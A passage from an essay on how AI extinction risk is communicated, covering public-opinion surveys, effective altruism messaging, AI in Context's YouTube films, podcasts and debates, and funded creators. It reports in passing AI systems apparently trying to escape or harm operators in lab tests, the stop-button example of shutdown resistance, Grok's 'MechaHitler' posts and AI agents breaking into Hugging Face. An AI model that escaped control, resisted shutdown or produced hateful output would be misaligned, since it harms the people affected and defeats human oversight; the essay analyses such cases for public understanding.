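| Version of the question | Britain: found extinction uniquely bad | United States: found extinction uniquely bad |
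|---|---|---|
| Plain question about humans | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The researchers concluded that people focus on the victims and overlook what comes later. The zebra results fit this, though the American sterility result did not differ significantly from the plain one. The percentages include only participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Counting every British participant gives 19% for the plain question, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the better future, so the pattern holds.

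A few sentences about the long term doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad, which is encouraging for anyone making films like Kurzgesagt's. Telling participants that the future would be wonderful had a larger effect, but a film-maker would have to convince viewers of that. Among 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 86% of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. A communicator from that group may easily forget that the audience doesn't already agree.

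In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) examined what people would do about the risk. In three surveys in the United States and China, between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants, which suggests that few people need convincing that it could happen.

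Of 185 Americans asked whether preventing human extinction should be society's very highest priority, 63% agreed. But 251 others, asked to rank it among eight issues, put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median respondent in the first group said the risk of extinction would have to reach 30% for preventing it to deserve top priority.

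Two experiments tried to change this:

- Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This cut the median risk at which they would put extinction first from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems.
- Some of another 568 Americans took a 10–15 minute course in multiplying probabilities by stakes. Their priorities stayed the same as everyone else's. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the course.

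Teaching the arithmetic behind longtermism made extinction seem less likely and no more urgent. The surveys date from 2022 to 2024 and concern extinction from any cause, so they can't show how people would rank AI after the events of 2026.

"Future generations" is a much more popular phrase. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011. In every country except Latvia (48%), most people agreed that society should reform to benefit future generations, even if that meant some sacrifices now. In its American samples, conservatives were less likely to feel responsible for future generations, but politics made about half as much difference as it did to feelings of responsibility for climate change.

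But the European question didn't specify the sacrifices, and many people were probably thinking of their grandchildren. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, doubt that longtermism can become a lasting value while people favour themselves and those close to them. The surveys fit that doubt better than the idea that the public is already longtermist.

### One message for strangers and another for members

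Critics have accused the movement of exploiting this gap. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, followed effective altruists' online discussions for four years and analysed 4,836 texts. She argues that vague phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" let the movement attract people through global poverty and then gradually lead some of them to AI and the far future.

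Her best evidence comes from people inside the movement. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge income to charity, recommended that a sister organisation talk publicly about lives saved and leave existential risk for "hardcore members". In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. Alexander agreed at the time that supporters of AI safety should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", though seven years later he recommended leading with the danger.

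The organisations' own publications make a secret plan hard to believe. 80,000 Hours has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its public list of problems since 2016. A 2019 guide for local groups warned that mentioning only poverty could feel like a "bait and switch". Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as hidden in plain sight. One member she quotes "never felt duped", while another compared the arrangement to a conspiracy or a church. Some people change their minds because they hear a good argument, and Gleiberman interviewed nobody, so she can show that some leaders favoured concealment but not how many recruits it misled.

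Torres makes a narrower charge in Salon. In 2019 MacAskill wrote that the stronger definition of longtermism was "probably right", but he chose the weaker one partly because it would appeal to more of the public. In 2022 he gave another reason, that he was more confident in the weaker claim. Both reasons can be true, and he gave both on a public forum, but readers of the book would not have known about the one concerning public appeal. Torres also suspects that MacAskill left vast populations of digital people out of the book because they sound too weird. MacAskill said on Reddit that he had wanted to include them but ran out of space.

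Funders have been similarly open. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio* grant provided $2.32 million for animated videos introducing effective altruism. The foundation's public database lists the grant under building a community to reduce global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also published a $50,000 contract for French videos about longtermism. Anyone can read these records, but few viewers will look them up to learn why a video was funded. The charge of secrecy is wrong, but there is good evidence that outsiders heard a different emphasis than members did, at least before 2016.

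### Danger now, the future later

Insiders once thought AI too strange to show the public, but public outreach now puts it first. 80,000 Hours and ControlAI both lead with a danger to people alive today. Alexander and Lifland, who had disagreed about how to present the risk, both later helped write AI 2027, the forecast that 80,000 Hours dramatised in its first long film. In one of the forecast's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030, which viewers can find alarming without any theory about future generations.

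This framing suits an audience that cares about future generations but considers extinction a lower priority than healthcare. It also ties the message to a timetable. In 2022 MacAskill warned that if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would have no reason to work on the next most important long-term problem, and whoever had frightened them would get a bad reputation. Progress has not slowed since, but communicators who talk about 2030 will have the same problem if that year passes safely.

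## How an AI risk video is made and finds viewers

80,000 Hours turned the AI 2027 forecast into *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the first long film on its YouTube channel AI in Context. Chana Messinger, who leads the team, described how they made it and the next film, including what went wrong, in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the films and does much of the scriptwriting. Phoebe Brooks, who has a background in film, directs and edits.

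### From an idea to a finished film

The team keeps a list of dozens of possible subjects and looks for stories it can use to explain a technical point. Before choosing a subject, it drafts titles, openings, and arguments for and against making the film. The first film needed little of this preparation because AI 2027 was already a story. The team also suspected that a plain film about why AI might be an existential risk would need viewers who already trusted the channel. That is debatable, since a dated prediction of human extinction arguably requires more trust than an argument viewers can check step by step.

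The team based its second film on a news story. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting Nazi and sexually harassing messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". When 80,000 Hours launched the film, it explained that many people would have heard of the incident, and that the incident was an excuse to talk about loss of control, xAI's safety record and the race between AI companies.

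Messinger's account gives these times:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Choosing a subject | Almost none for the first film, one to three weeks for the second |
| Outline and script | Three to four weeks |
| Main filming | Two to three days |
| Editing, interviews, reshoots and preparing the launch | About four and a half weeks |
| Whole production | About 9 weeks for the first film, 11 for the second |
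| Changing titles and thumbnails | Days to weeks after launch |

Staff spent about 450 hours on the first film. Messinger assumed the same total for the second without asking people again, and she did not break the hours down by stage. The total probably leaves out the hired crew and much of Brooks's work, because Brooks did not join the staff full time until later.

Writing limits how many films the team can make. A script needs solid research, a strong opening and a storyline that has room for the technical points. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for an assistant to Floyd, asked for someone to check facts and read drafts as a viewer would, noticing where they got confused or wanted to click away. These two jobs can conflict, because a qualification that makes a claim accurate may bore viewers.

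Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on the script, and the advisers approve the film before launch. Reviewers can catch a false statement more easily than an omission, and one critic complained that the AI 2027 film left out important caveats. In the second film, the team knowingly trimmed parts of the MechaHitler story and skipped many counterarguments, and it asked viewers whether that was all right.

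The team rents a studio and hires camera, lighting and sound specialists, who shoot on professional cinema cameras. Messinger had expected something closer to the news site Vox's explainers and calls the cinematic look "kind of a lucky accident". Editing takes much longer than filming. One round of revision can bring more than 200 comments, on anything from a cut that feels too fast to a section that may need reshooting. The team was still rewriting the script at the last minute on both films, so it had to reshoot some parts and record extra narration.

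The team tries to launch on a Wednesday, which leaves working days for changing the title and the thumbnail, the still image people see before deciding whether to click. It also prepares short clips for other platforms, a web page with next steps for viewers, and a newsletter, which went to 500,000 people for the first film.

The third film, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took much longer to write and came out in early 2026. Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours. According to 80,000 Hours, the team also spoke to a sitting member of Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, who had different views of the book.

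Messinger had written that averaging more than three months per film seemed bad to her because advanced AI might arrive soon. By May 2026, about ten months after its first release, the channel had three films, slightly behind that pace. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for an operations manager, listed four full-time staff and called for someone to develop a second channel.

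80,000 Hours also has a quicker format outside AI in Context. In its *Half-year update*, it announced that its podcast team would try explainers in which a host talks straight to the camera. By autumn 2026 the hosts were using them to respond to events such as the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 80,000 Hours said its content from that period included its most popular monologue so far.

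### What the first two films drew

The figures for December 2025 were:

| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes per 100 views | About 4 | About 6 |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |

The first film, on AI 2027, drew about 180 to 600 times as many views as the team had expected, and it kept gaining views for months. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest* (2025) reported three million in August, and the film had six million when the second one came out on 2 October. By May 2026 it had passed 10 million, the MechaHitler film 3 million, and the third film 1 million.

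The first film's three-month head start explains little of the gap in views between the two. Each film's views grew by roughly a tenth after December, and the first still had more than three times as many as the second. The second film won a public vote, the People's Voice award for documentary storytelling, according to the Webby Awards page *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026).

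In its review of the period up to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its material in 2025 as in all of 2024, mainly because of video.

Viewers watched an average of 29% of the AI 2027 film, so a large share of them missed the ending, where Messinger thinks the film has its emotional weight. A caveat or a call to action placed there reaches fewer people than one near the beginning. The average doesn't show when the typical viewer left. It would be the same if everyone had left after 29% of the film or if 29% of viewers had watched to the end and the rest had left at once, and the actual pattern must be somewhere between the two.

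It is also hard to say whether 29% is good. Messinger's benchmark, a solid average of 40–50% for long videos, came from the chatbot Claude, and she thought it was much too high. 80,000 Hours' own earlier videos are a safer comparison. Viewers watched 23.3% of one about AI and 34.8% of one about biosecurity.

A reader of the retrospective converted the percentages into average viewing times of about 10 minutes for the first film and 13.5 for the second. But dividing Messinger's total watch hours by her view counts gives a little over nine minutes for both. So viewers may not have spent longer on the second film, despite its higher percentage.

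View counts can be unreliable. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, Jeff Geerling described a substantial fall in views during 2025 while his advertising income and viewers' engagement held steady. He suspected that a popular ad blocker had started to block the signal YouTube uses to count views, which would mean that people were watching as much as before but YouTube was counting fewer views.

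### How a recommendation system chooses an audience

Links from outside YouTube brought only 4% of the first film's views and 1.1% of the second's. The rest came from inside YouTube, where the recommendation system has a large influence on what people see. YouTube keeps the exact formula to itself, but systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The system narrows an enormous catalogue to a few hundred candidates for one person, based on what that person and people with similar habits have watched.
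2. It estimates how likely the person is to click on each candidate, how long they would watch and whether they would be glad they did.
3. It shows the candidates with the best estimates. Each showing is called an impression.
4. It records what the person does and revises its estimates for similar people.

The click rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Suppose the system shows the thumbnails of two videos 10,000 times each. The first has a startling thumbnail and a click rate of 8%, but viewers leave after three minutes on average. That makes 800 views and 2,400 minutes. The second has a click rate of 5%, but its viewers stay for ten minutes on average, which makes 500 views and 5,000 minutes. A system that mainly optimizes for watch time will recommend the second video more, even though it gets fewer clicks.

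The early response matters because a new video has no track record. If the first few thousand people click and keep watching, the recommendation system is more likely to show the video to a wider group. If they don't, it can show other videos instead. Many creators therefore work hard for early views. In *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* (Woodhouse), a video-maker for an AI industry watchdog sends newsletter readers to YouTube because early views apparently help with the algorithm, "or some such hocus pocus". Creators can see how the system treats a video but not why, and early views could hurt a video if loyal followers click on it and leave after a minute.

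Messinger noticed that the AI 2027 film's click rate rose over time. She took this to mean that the viewers YouTube found liked the film even more than the first viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. She may be right, but the team was also replacing weak thumbnails with better ones during those weeks, which would raise the click rate even with the same audience.

YouTube has a "hype" leaderboard, where viewers vote for videos they want others to see. The MechaHitler film got enough votes to appear on it but didn't, which would fit some creators' belief that YouTube holds back videos that mention violence or sex. But Messinger doubted that YouTube was doing much to suppress the film, because it still got millions of views and a normal ratio of comments to views.

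### Testing thumbnails

In an A/B test, the platform shows different thumbnails for the same video to different people during the same period and compares the results. Because it assigns the thumbnails at random, a difference in the results probably comes from the thumbnail if enough people have seen each one.

The AI in Context team launches each video with a few competing thumbnails and makes most of the others later. 80,000 Hours reported dozens of versions for each film, and at least two of the three that eventually won were made after launch. If a thumbnail is doing well, the designers make more like it, and if none is, they try something very different. They usually change the title at a different time so they can tell which change made the difference. The team once tested thumbnails before launch with paid advertisements, but the results did not match later results on YouTube.

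Someone on the team checks the video's numbers almost continuously for the first few days. YouTube updates them about every half hour. The team has found that results often change considerably between three and six hours after release, then tend to settle.

Early results mislead partly because the samples are small. Suppose two thumbnails are equally good, and each is clicked by 5% of the people who see it. After 1,000 impressions each, luck alone will put one at least a percentage point ahead about three times in ten. After 20,000 impressions each, a gap that large will almost never happen.

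The audience can also change. The first people to see a new film may be subscribers who recognise Floyd's face, while people who see it in the evening may be strangers who respond better to a graph, so the best thumbnail for the first group may not be the best for the second.

Constant checking makes the problem worse. The team gets updates every half hour, so it has twelve chances in six hours to see a gap and stop the test. Someone who stops at the first gap that passes the usual 5% significance test will pick a false winner about one time in five, instead of one in twenty. The team does stop early when a thumbnail is clearly failing. This is a reasonable risk because wrongly dropping a good thumbnail loses some views, but keeping a bad one through the busiest hours may lose more.

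The AI in Context films collect impressions quickly, and a small channel might need days to get as many, so six hours is not a general rule.

The team has learned that large text works and that graphs are "surprisingly strong". The host's face helps only sometimes. Sensational wording such as "dark reign" did not reliably do better either, which suggests that testing does not always push a channel towards cruder packaging. But a test compares only the versions that someone has made, and it measures viewers' response, not accuracy. For example, a test of clicks would have supported Spartz's change from "blackmail" to "murder" in a title.

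### What the team knows and what it guesses

Only the thumbnail tests compare similar viewers who saw different things. The team's other explanations of why a film succeeded are guesses, as Messinger says. She attributes the AI 2027 film's success to its subject, cinematic look, opening and emotional ending, Floyd's charm and knowledge, the serious researchers it cites, the newsletter and the thumbnails. The film had all of these at once, so the team can't tell from its success which of them mattered.

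The subject is the explanation with the best independent support. The BBC World Service also made a video about AI 2027, which did unusually well for the BBC, and the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan made one that got about eight times her average views. Three very different channels had a hit with the same story, which makes it less likely that Floyd or the lighting was the main cause. But hits are easier to notice, and a fair count would include any AI 2027 videos that few people watched.

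The team planned the MechaHitler film partly to test whether high production value matters, whether a story matters, and whether 35 to 40 minutes is a good length. The film passed a million views, so none of these features prevents a film from reaching a large audience. But the team had no version without them for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether any of them helped. The film did show that the channel could succeed with a story it had written itself.

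Messinger suggests that the second film did less well than the first because it was harder to share, less novel and weaker towards the end. Links from outside YouTube, a rough measure of sharing, brought the first film about 356,000 views and the second about 30,000, a difference that accounts for only around 5% of the 6.2 million gap in total views. Sharing might still have mattered indirectly, if it led YouTube to recommend the first film more. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice, but Messinger saw no clear effect on its views.

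Regression to the mean may be a sufficient explanation. An extraordinary result usually owes something to luck, so the next one is likely to be more ordinary. Before the second film came out, Messinger wrote that people should expect a lot of regression.

She also listed watch time among the things that probably matter less, because AI in Context's figures seemed lower than those of 80,000 Hours' other channel. This is weak evidence, since nine or ten minutes is a long time to keep someone watching, even if it is under a third of the film, and a recommendation system may reward minutes watched. She has a better argument for making long films. A five-minute video would probably do poorly on YouTube, and a shorter film would not take proportionally less work, because much of the effort goes into working out how to tell the story.

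### What each style can convey

AI in Context's style is only one way to present AI risk on screen. A fair comparison of styles would present the same argument in each and question randomly chosen viewers afterwards. Without that comparison, the films at least show what each style can include.

A presenter-led documentary can show a person weighing the evidence. Floyd can say which parts of a book he believes, and viewers can hear a congressman or a former official disagree. The style also adds feeling. One reader of the announcement by Chana and Aric had already read AI 2027 but found the film more moving. However, a likeable host makes poor arguments more persuasive as well as good ones.

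Combining a story with an argument is also difficult. One viewer of the third film thought it was too technical for a general audience. Another couldn't tell why Sable, the AI in the story, released a virus. If the point was that nobody would know why, this viewer thought the film should have said so.

Robert Miles can spend a whole video on a single problem. In a 2017 video for the channel Computerphile, he imagined a robot that gets a reward for making tea and has a stop button. If the robot gets no reward when the button is pressed, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. If it gets the same reward for being stopped as for making tea, it can press the button itself, which is quicker. If it gets the reward only when a human presses the button, it has a reason to make the human want to. Viewers see why each obvious fix fails and can check the reasoning themselves. But they need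 patience, and they learn little about what companies or governments are doing.

Animation suits thought experiments that nobody could film. Rational Animations adapted Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a machine that grants wishes. A man asks it to get his mother away from a burning building, and an explosion throws her clear and kills her. Viewers can quickly grasp that a literal instruction leaves out most of what we want. But the film-makers decide everything that happens in the story, so it can clarify an idea without being evidence that real AI systems behave this way.

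Species tells suspenseful, high-stakes stories, often starting from real research. This gives people who would never read a technical paper a reason to care about an experiment. Details that slow the story down are the most likely to be lost, such as how artificial the test was, how often the alarming behaviour occurred, and what the system did the rest of the time. Viewers need those details to judge how worried to be, so a dramatic film has to include them near the beginning, before many viewers leave.

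## Podcasts, long interviews and debates

A long conversation has room for details that a dramatic film tends to lose and caveats that a short video might cut. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed laboratory tests in which AI systems apparently tried to escape, or to kill their operators when researchers fooled them into thinking they could. Soares, the MIRI president, immediately added that it was hard to know how much to read into this, because the systems might have been playing a role.

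Listeners to a long conversation can also hear a speaker deal with an objection, which tells them more about how that person reasons than a prepared script does. How much they learn depends on who raises the objections, and that varies with the format:

- In an expert interview, a prepared host questions a specialist for people who want to understand the subject. The 80,000 Hours Podcast and Nathan Labenz's show The Cognitive Revolution mostly work this way.
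- In an adversarial debate, two people argue opposite sides and the host looks for the point where they part. Doom Debates is the main example.
- In a guest appearance, an advocate visits somebody else's show to reach its audience. The host often knows that audience much better than the subject.

### Who listens

80,000 Hours estimated that people spent 374,880 hours with its podcast in 2024. By June 2025 they were listening and watching at a rate of 560,000 hours a year. People watched the AI 2027 film for nearly four times as many hours in about five months as they spent with the podcast in all of 2024, but over millions of short viewings. The podcast has a smaller audience, which Lucia De Santis of 80,000 Hours put at tens of thousands of people in August 2026, including some in government and at leading AI companies.

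In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira reported that the show had more than 20,000 viewing hours a month on YouTube and over 10,000 podcast downloads. He thought the Dwarkesh Podcast, a well-known interview show that often covers AI, had about 25 times as many hours, which would be at least half a million a month.

Most people who listen to a three-hour interview about AI risk already thought the subject was important. After 80,000 Hours made AI its podcast's main subject, one long-time listener complained that it had become a niche show for people who already thought AI very important. Video may widen the audience, because YouTube recommends episodes to people who weren't looking for them. YouTube's share of the podcast's listening and viewing time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. However, 80,000 Hours suspects that the new viewers are less engaged.

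### An interviewer's questions

In October 2025 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released Rob Wiblin's interview with Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that year. Karnofsky argued that, for many people, a job at a company like Anthropic is the best way to steer AGI in a good direction.

Going by 80,000 Hours' published chapter times, Karnofsky had about 11 minutes to make the case. Wiblin then spent nearly 19 minutes on whether anyone can trust Anthropic, whether it can compete while paying for safety work, and what would make it stop building AGI. Much later he asked whether Anthropic would make any difference at all. A listener would learn the main reasons to doubt Karnofsky's advice, but would hear him answer each one with no critic there to reply.

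Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in it. The episode's description says so plainly. In the conversation, the chapter on whether this biases him begins three hours and 42 minutes in and lasts about four and a half minutes. Many people will have stopped listening by then, so the disclosure in the description matters.

An interviewer can also critically examine a plan that sounds reasonable when summarized in a sentence. AI companies say they will use AI to make later AI safe. Wiblin and the researcher Ajeya Cotra went through what this plan assumes, and pointed out that no company had committed to moving a specific amount of AI labour to safety work when the time came.

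Friendly hosts may go easier on their own side, but 80,000 Hours has published some awkward criticism. In November 2026 it re-released an interview from another podcast in which Jeremie Harris, who runs the firm Gladstone AI, accused Open Philanthropy of discouraging outsiders from briefing Washington. The episode notes disclosed that Open Philanthropy is 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

### A debate about banning superintelligence

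In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira brought together Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, and Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Ball argued that a ban needs a legal definition, and that any definition would cover useful systems. He could imagine an AI that solved famous mathematical problems and outperformed every lawyer and programmer without threatening anyone. He also argued that developers have to build much of a system to find out whether it is safe, so a ban would give one officially approved group a monopoly.

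Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A regulator could list unacceptable harms and make companies show, before release, that the risk of each was small enough, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not a ban. In his closing statement, he noted that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement. People who had only read the statement would not have known that its leading supporter had such a different law in mind.

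Ball made concessions too, accepting that suing a company doesn't help if the damage exceeds everything it owns or if everyone is dead. He said he would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but wouldn't worry about the outcome. But he expected a real regulator to block good models to protect jobs. His worst fear was tyranny, in which a few people control AI, a protected middle class lives off them, and a large underclass has almost no say. He thought licensing would make this more likely. Listeners therefore heard a serious opposing case that did not depend on AI being harmless.

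The debate was less informative when it turned to numbers, because Ball and Tegmark estimated different things. Shapira asked both for their P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Ball said 0.01% "or something like that", and Tegmark said over 90%. Ball's figure was the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people. Tegmark's was the chance that humans lose control if companies can legally release superintelligence without safety standards, and he was fairly optimistic that governments would not allow that. Shapira then summed up the contrast as "0.1% versus 90%", overstating Ball's figure by a factor of ten.

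Labenz later released the debate on his own show and gave his listeners more information than viewers of the original had. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he told them before the debate began that Ball had since written that he made his number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Labenz also disclosed that he had signed FLI's statement and admitted that he didn't love the idea of an FDA for AI.

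Nobody corrected Tegmark's main historical example. He said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and Shapira later spoke of "hundreds of thousands". The drug actually harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The true story supports Tegmark's proposal better than the false one, so the error also weakened his own side's case.

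Ball also comes across differently without an opponent. Anyone who remembers only his 0.01% figure would be surprised by his interview with Wiblin, where he said he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years and called AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

Some debates use better tools than P(doom) for locating a disagreement. In another episode, Shapira took his guest along the "Doom Train", a sequence of steps in the argument, to find where he got off. At a conference in June 2026, Shapira defended three claims against a series of challengers, with the audience voting on when to change them:

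1. Godlike AI is coming soon.
2. We won't align the first such systems, meaning make them pursue the goals we intend.
3. Even if we do, the result will be lethal.

The second and third claims describe separate routes to disaster, so refuting one doesn't rule out the other. Suppose someone gives the first claim an 80% chance and each of the others 50%, and assumes that unaligned systems would kill everyone. Half of the cases with godlike AI end in disaster because of the second claim, and half of the remainder because of the third. The total risk is therefore 75% of 80%, or 60%. Separate estimates let listeners see which one they disagree with.

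Liv Boeree hosts what she calls "anti-debates". In one, Ball and AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, first argued normally about regulation. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own. This should make it harder to win by performing well, although Boeree describes the format as experimental.

### Advocates on other people's shows

Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) is the best-known guest appearance in the field. Bankless is a cryptocurrency podcast, and its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, opened by asking about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said ChatGPT itself was not dangerous, then spent most of the next hour and a half explaining why he expected a later AI to kill everyone.

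He had time to explain his reasoning, and said that natural selection shaped humans solely to pass on their genes, yet humans invented condoms. Training an AI towards one goal could likewise produce a system that pursues a different one once its circumstances change.

The hosts asked sensible questions, such as why an AI couldn't be kind to us, or ignore us as we mostly ignore ants. They also asked whether Yudkowsky's view was the consensus and what the best case against it was. He said it wasn't, but that eminent critics hadn't engaged with the arguments and better-informed ones were too optimistic. Listeners therefore heard the opposing case only from someone who thought little of it. Adams admitted in his introduction that he didn't know enough to disagree and that the two hosts had been unprepared. They tried to repair this, and the *Transcript* of a follow-up session includes the obvious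 objection that people could ask AIs to help solve the alignment problem.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours proposing reasons why AI might not kill us all. He directed listeners in a hurry to the 69 minutes that covered the main ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on shows with very different audiences. In *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) asked both why many prominent people in technology remain sceptical. Soares also talked to the political scientist Yascha Mounk for Persuasion and appeared on right-wing populist Steve Bannon's show.

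Jon Bateman's interview with Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, shows what a good general host can and can't do. Bateman called the book one of the most important in years, but he also told listeners that Soares was in a minority of his field in wanting AI research to stop. He asked what was wrong with the work of researchers who are trying to understand what happens inside an AI or to build better oversight. Soares instead said that many of those researchers would privately welcome a halt, and that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25% chance of collapsing. He promised to explain why he thought even that figure was too low, but the conversation moved on, and he only repeated that humanity would have one try.

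Soares also said he thought 49% of the field saw more than a 10% chance of AI killing us all. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Soares's figure was therefore reasonable, but Bateman didn't ask where it came from, so listeners couldn't tell.

Bateman was much tougher on the proposed treaty because he had worked on international rules for cyber operations. He asked what would happen if a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea broke it. Soares listed diplomacy, monitoring and then sabotage, like the Stuxnet virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, with force as a last resort. Bateman replied that Stuxnet had only bought time before Israel and the United States attacked Iran anyway. He also asked why countries that are behind would accept a freeze that kept them there.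 Listeners learned a good deal about the political case against Soares but very little about the technical one.

### Trust in hosts, and whether debate polarises

In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial interaction" for the feeling of personal acquaintance that broadcasters give their audiences. A podcast host whom people hear every week is well placed to create this feeling. Listeners also tend to believe what they hear. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, nearly nine in ten Americans who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate.

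This helps a guest whom the host respects. Adams told his audience that Yudkowsky had left him shaken and compared the interview to hearing a terminal diagnosis. Regular listeners could reasonably take Adams's alarm as a reason to worry, but he had just told them he couldn't judge the argument.

An interviewer who asks a fluent guest tough questions may make the guest more persuasive, even if the answers are poor. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments found messages that raise and rebut objections to be more persuasive than one-sided messages. A second expert who can reply to the guest gives the audience some protection against being persuaded by a poor answer.

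It is less clear whether hearing both sides drives people further apart. In a 1979 experiment, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies. Each group thought the study supporting its view was better, and reported holding that view more strongly afterwards. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three larger experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found that people generally moved towards the evidence they read, whatever they had believed before. This is fairly good news for debates, but reading evidence may affect people differently from watching a guest lose an argument on a favourite host's show.

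### What a clip keeps

Far more people may see a minute of a conversation than hear all of it. Shapira says larger donations to Doom Debates pay for clips and TikTok shorts, among other things. At 80,000 Hours, producers help choose each episode's title, thumbnail and cold open (a short extract placed before the introduction).

In the 101-second cold open of the debate between Tegmark and Ball, Ball says that comparisons between the FDA and AI are poor, Tegmark says he is confused, and Ball asks to make an uninterrupted point. In the full debate, Ball then explains that the FDA was built to test drugs on large populations, so it is badly suited to personalised treatments, and that rules for AI could lock in mistaken assumptions in the same way. The cold open omits this explanation and skips to his prediction that regulation would have "tons of side effects".

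It also stops Tegmark's answer about P(doom) just before the number, and follows it with Ball's remark that AI companies wouldn't release a model that might overthrow the government. It leaves out Tegmark's reply that the makers of thalidomide hadn't known what their drug would do. This works well as a trailer because both men appear and viewers want to know what comes next, but someone who watches nothing else learns that they disagree without learning why.

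Bankless made a much shorter extract, turning 19 seconds of its interview into a digital collectible and giving 10% of the proceeds to MIRI. In it, Yudkowsky says that "the first powerful AI is evil" and that nobody knows how to make it good. Elsewhere in the interview, he told the hosts that the AI wouldn't hate us but would have other uses for our atoms. The extract quotes him accurately, but anyone who hears only those 19 seconds will think he is warning about a malicious machine.

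## Paying established creators and telling viewers who paid

Regular viewers often trust a creator as they would an acquaintance, and a group with no audience of its own can pay for access to that trust. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (2025), Akshyae Singh, who also leads the Frame Fellowship, told donors that creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers are worth paying because their audiences find them authentic and relatable. Those audiences have an interest in knowing when somebody has paid for a message and how much of it the payer decided.

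### What the payer controls

The usual deals give the payer control over different things:

- A grant supports a channel or a series. The funder chooses whom to support and whether to renew, but may never see a script.
- A commission pays for particular videos. The payer chooses the subject, and may negotiate a right to comment on the script or approve it.
- A sponsored segment is a short message inside a video about something else. The sponsor often supplies the wording, and the creator decides the rest.
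- Payment by results gives the creator a fee for views or clicks. The payer can leave the wording alone, because the creator earns more by finding whatever words get the biggest response.

Hiding any of these deals stops viewers from taking the payment into account, but it doesn't give the payer more control over the video.

How much a funder controls the wording is a poor guide to its influence. Viewers who know that a sponsor wrote a one-minute segment can treat it as an advertisement, but a channel that relies on one grant for its salaries may avoid annoying the funder even if the funder never gives it instructions.

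The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can influence what the creators in its accelerator say as a group without editing their work, mostly through its choice of applicants. The accelerator's planned budget is $100,000 a month, according to its application form and The Philadelphia Inquirer. The money can go to a daily TikTok news account, a newsletter about research papers, or a few videos on an existing channel. Since September 2026, FLI has given priority to the AI industry's "race-to-replace", to harms and incidents, and to how people might lose control of advanced AI. A creator who wanted to argue that these fears are exaggerated would have little reason to apply. FLI requires all the creators it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform.

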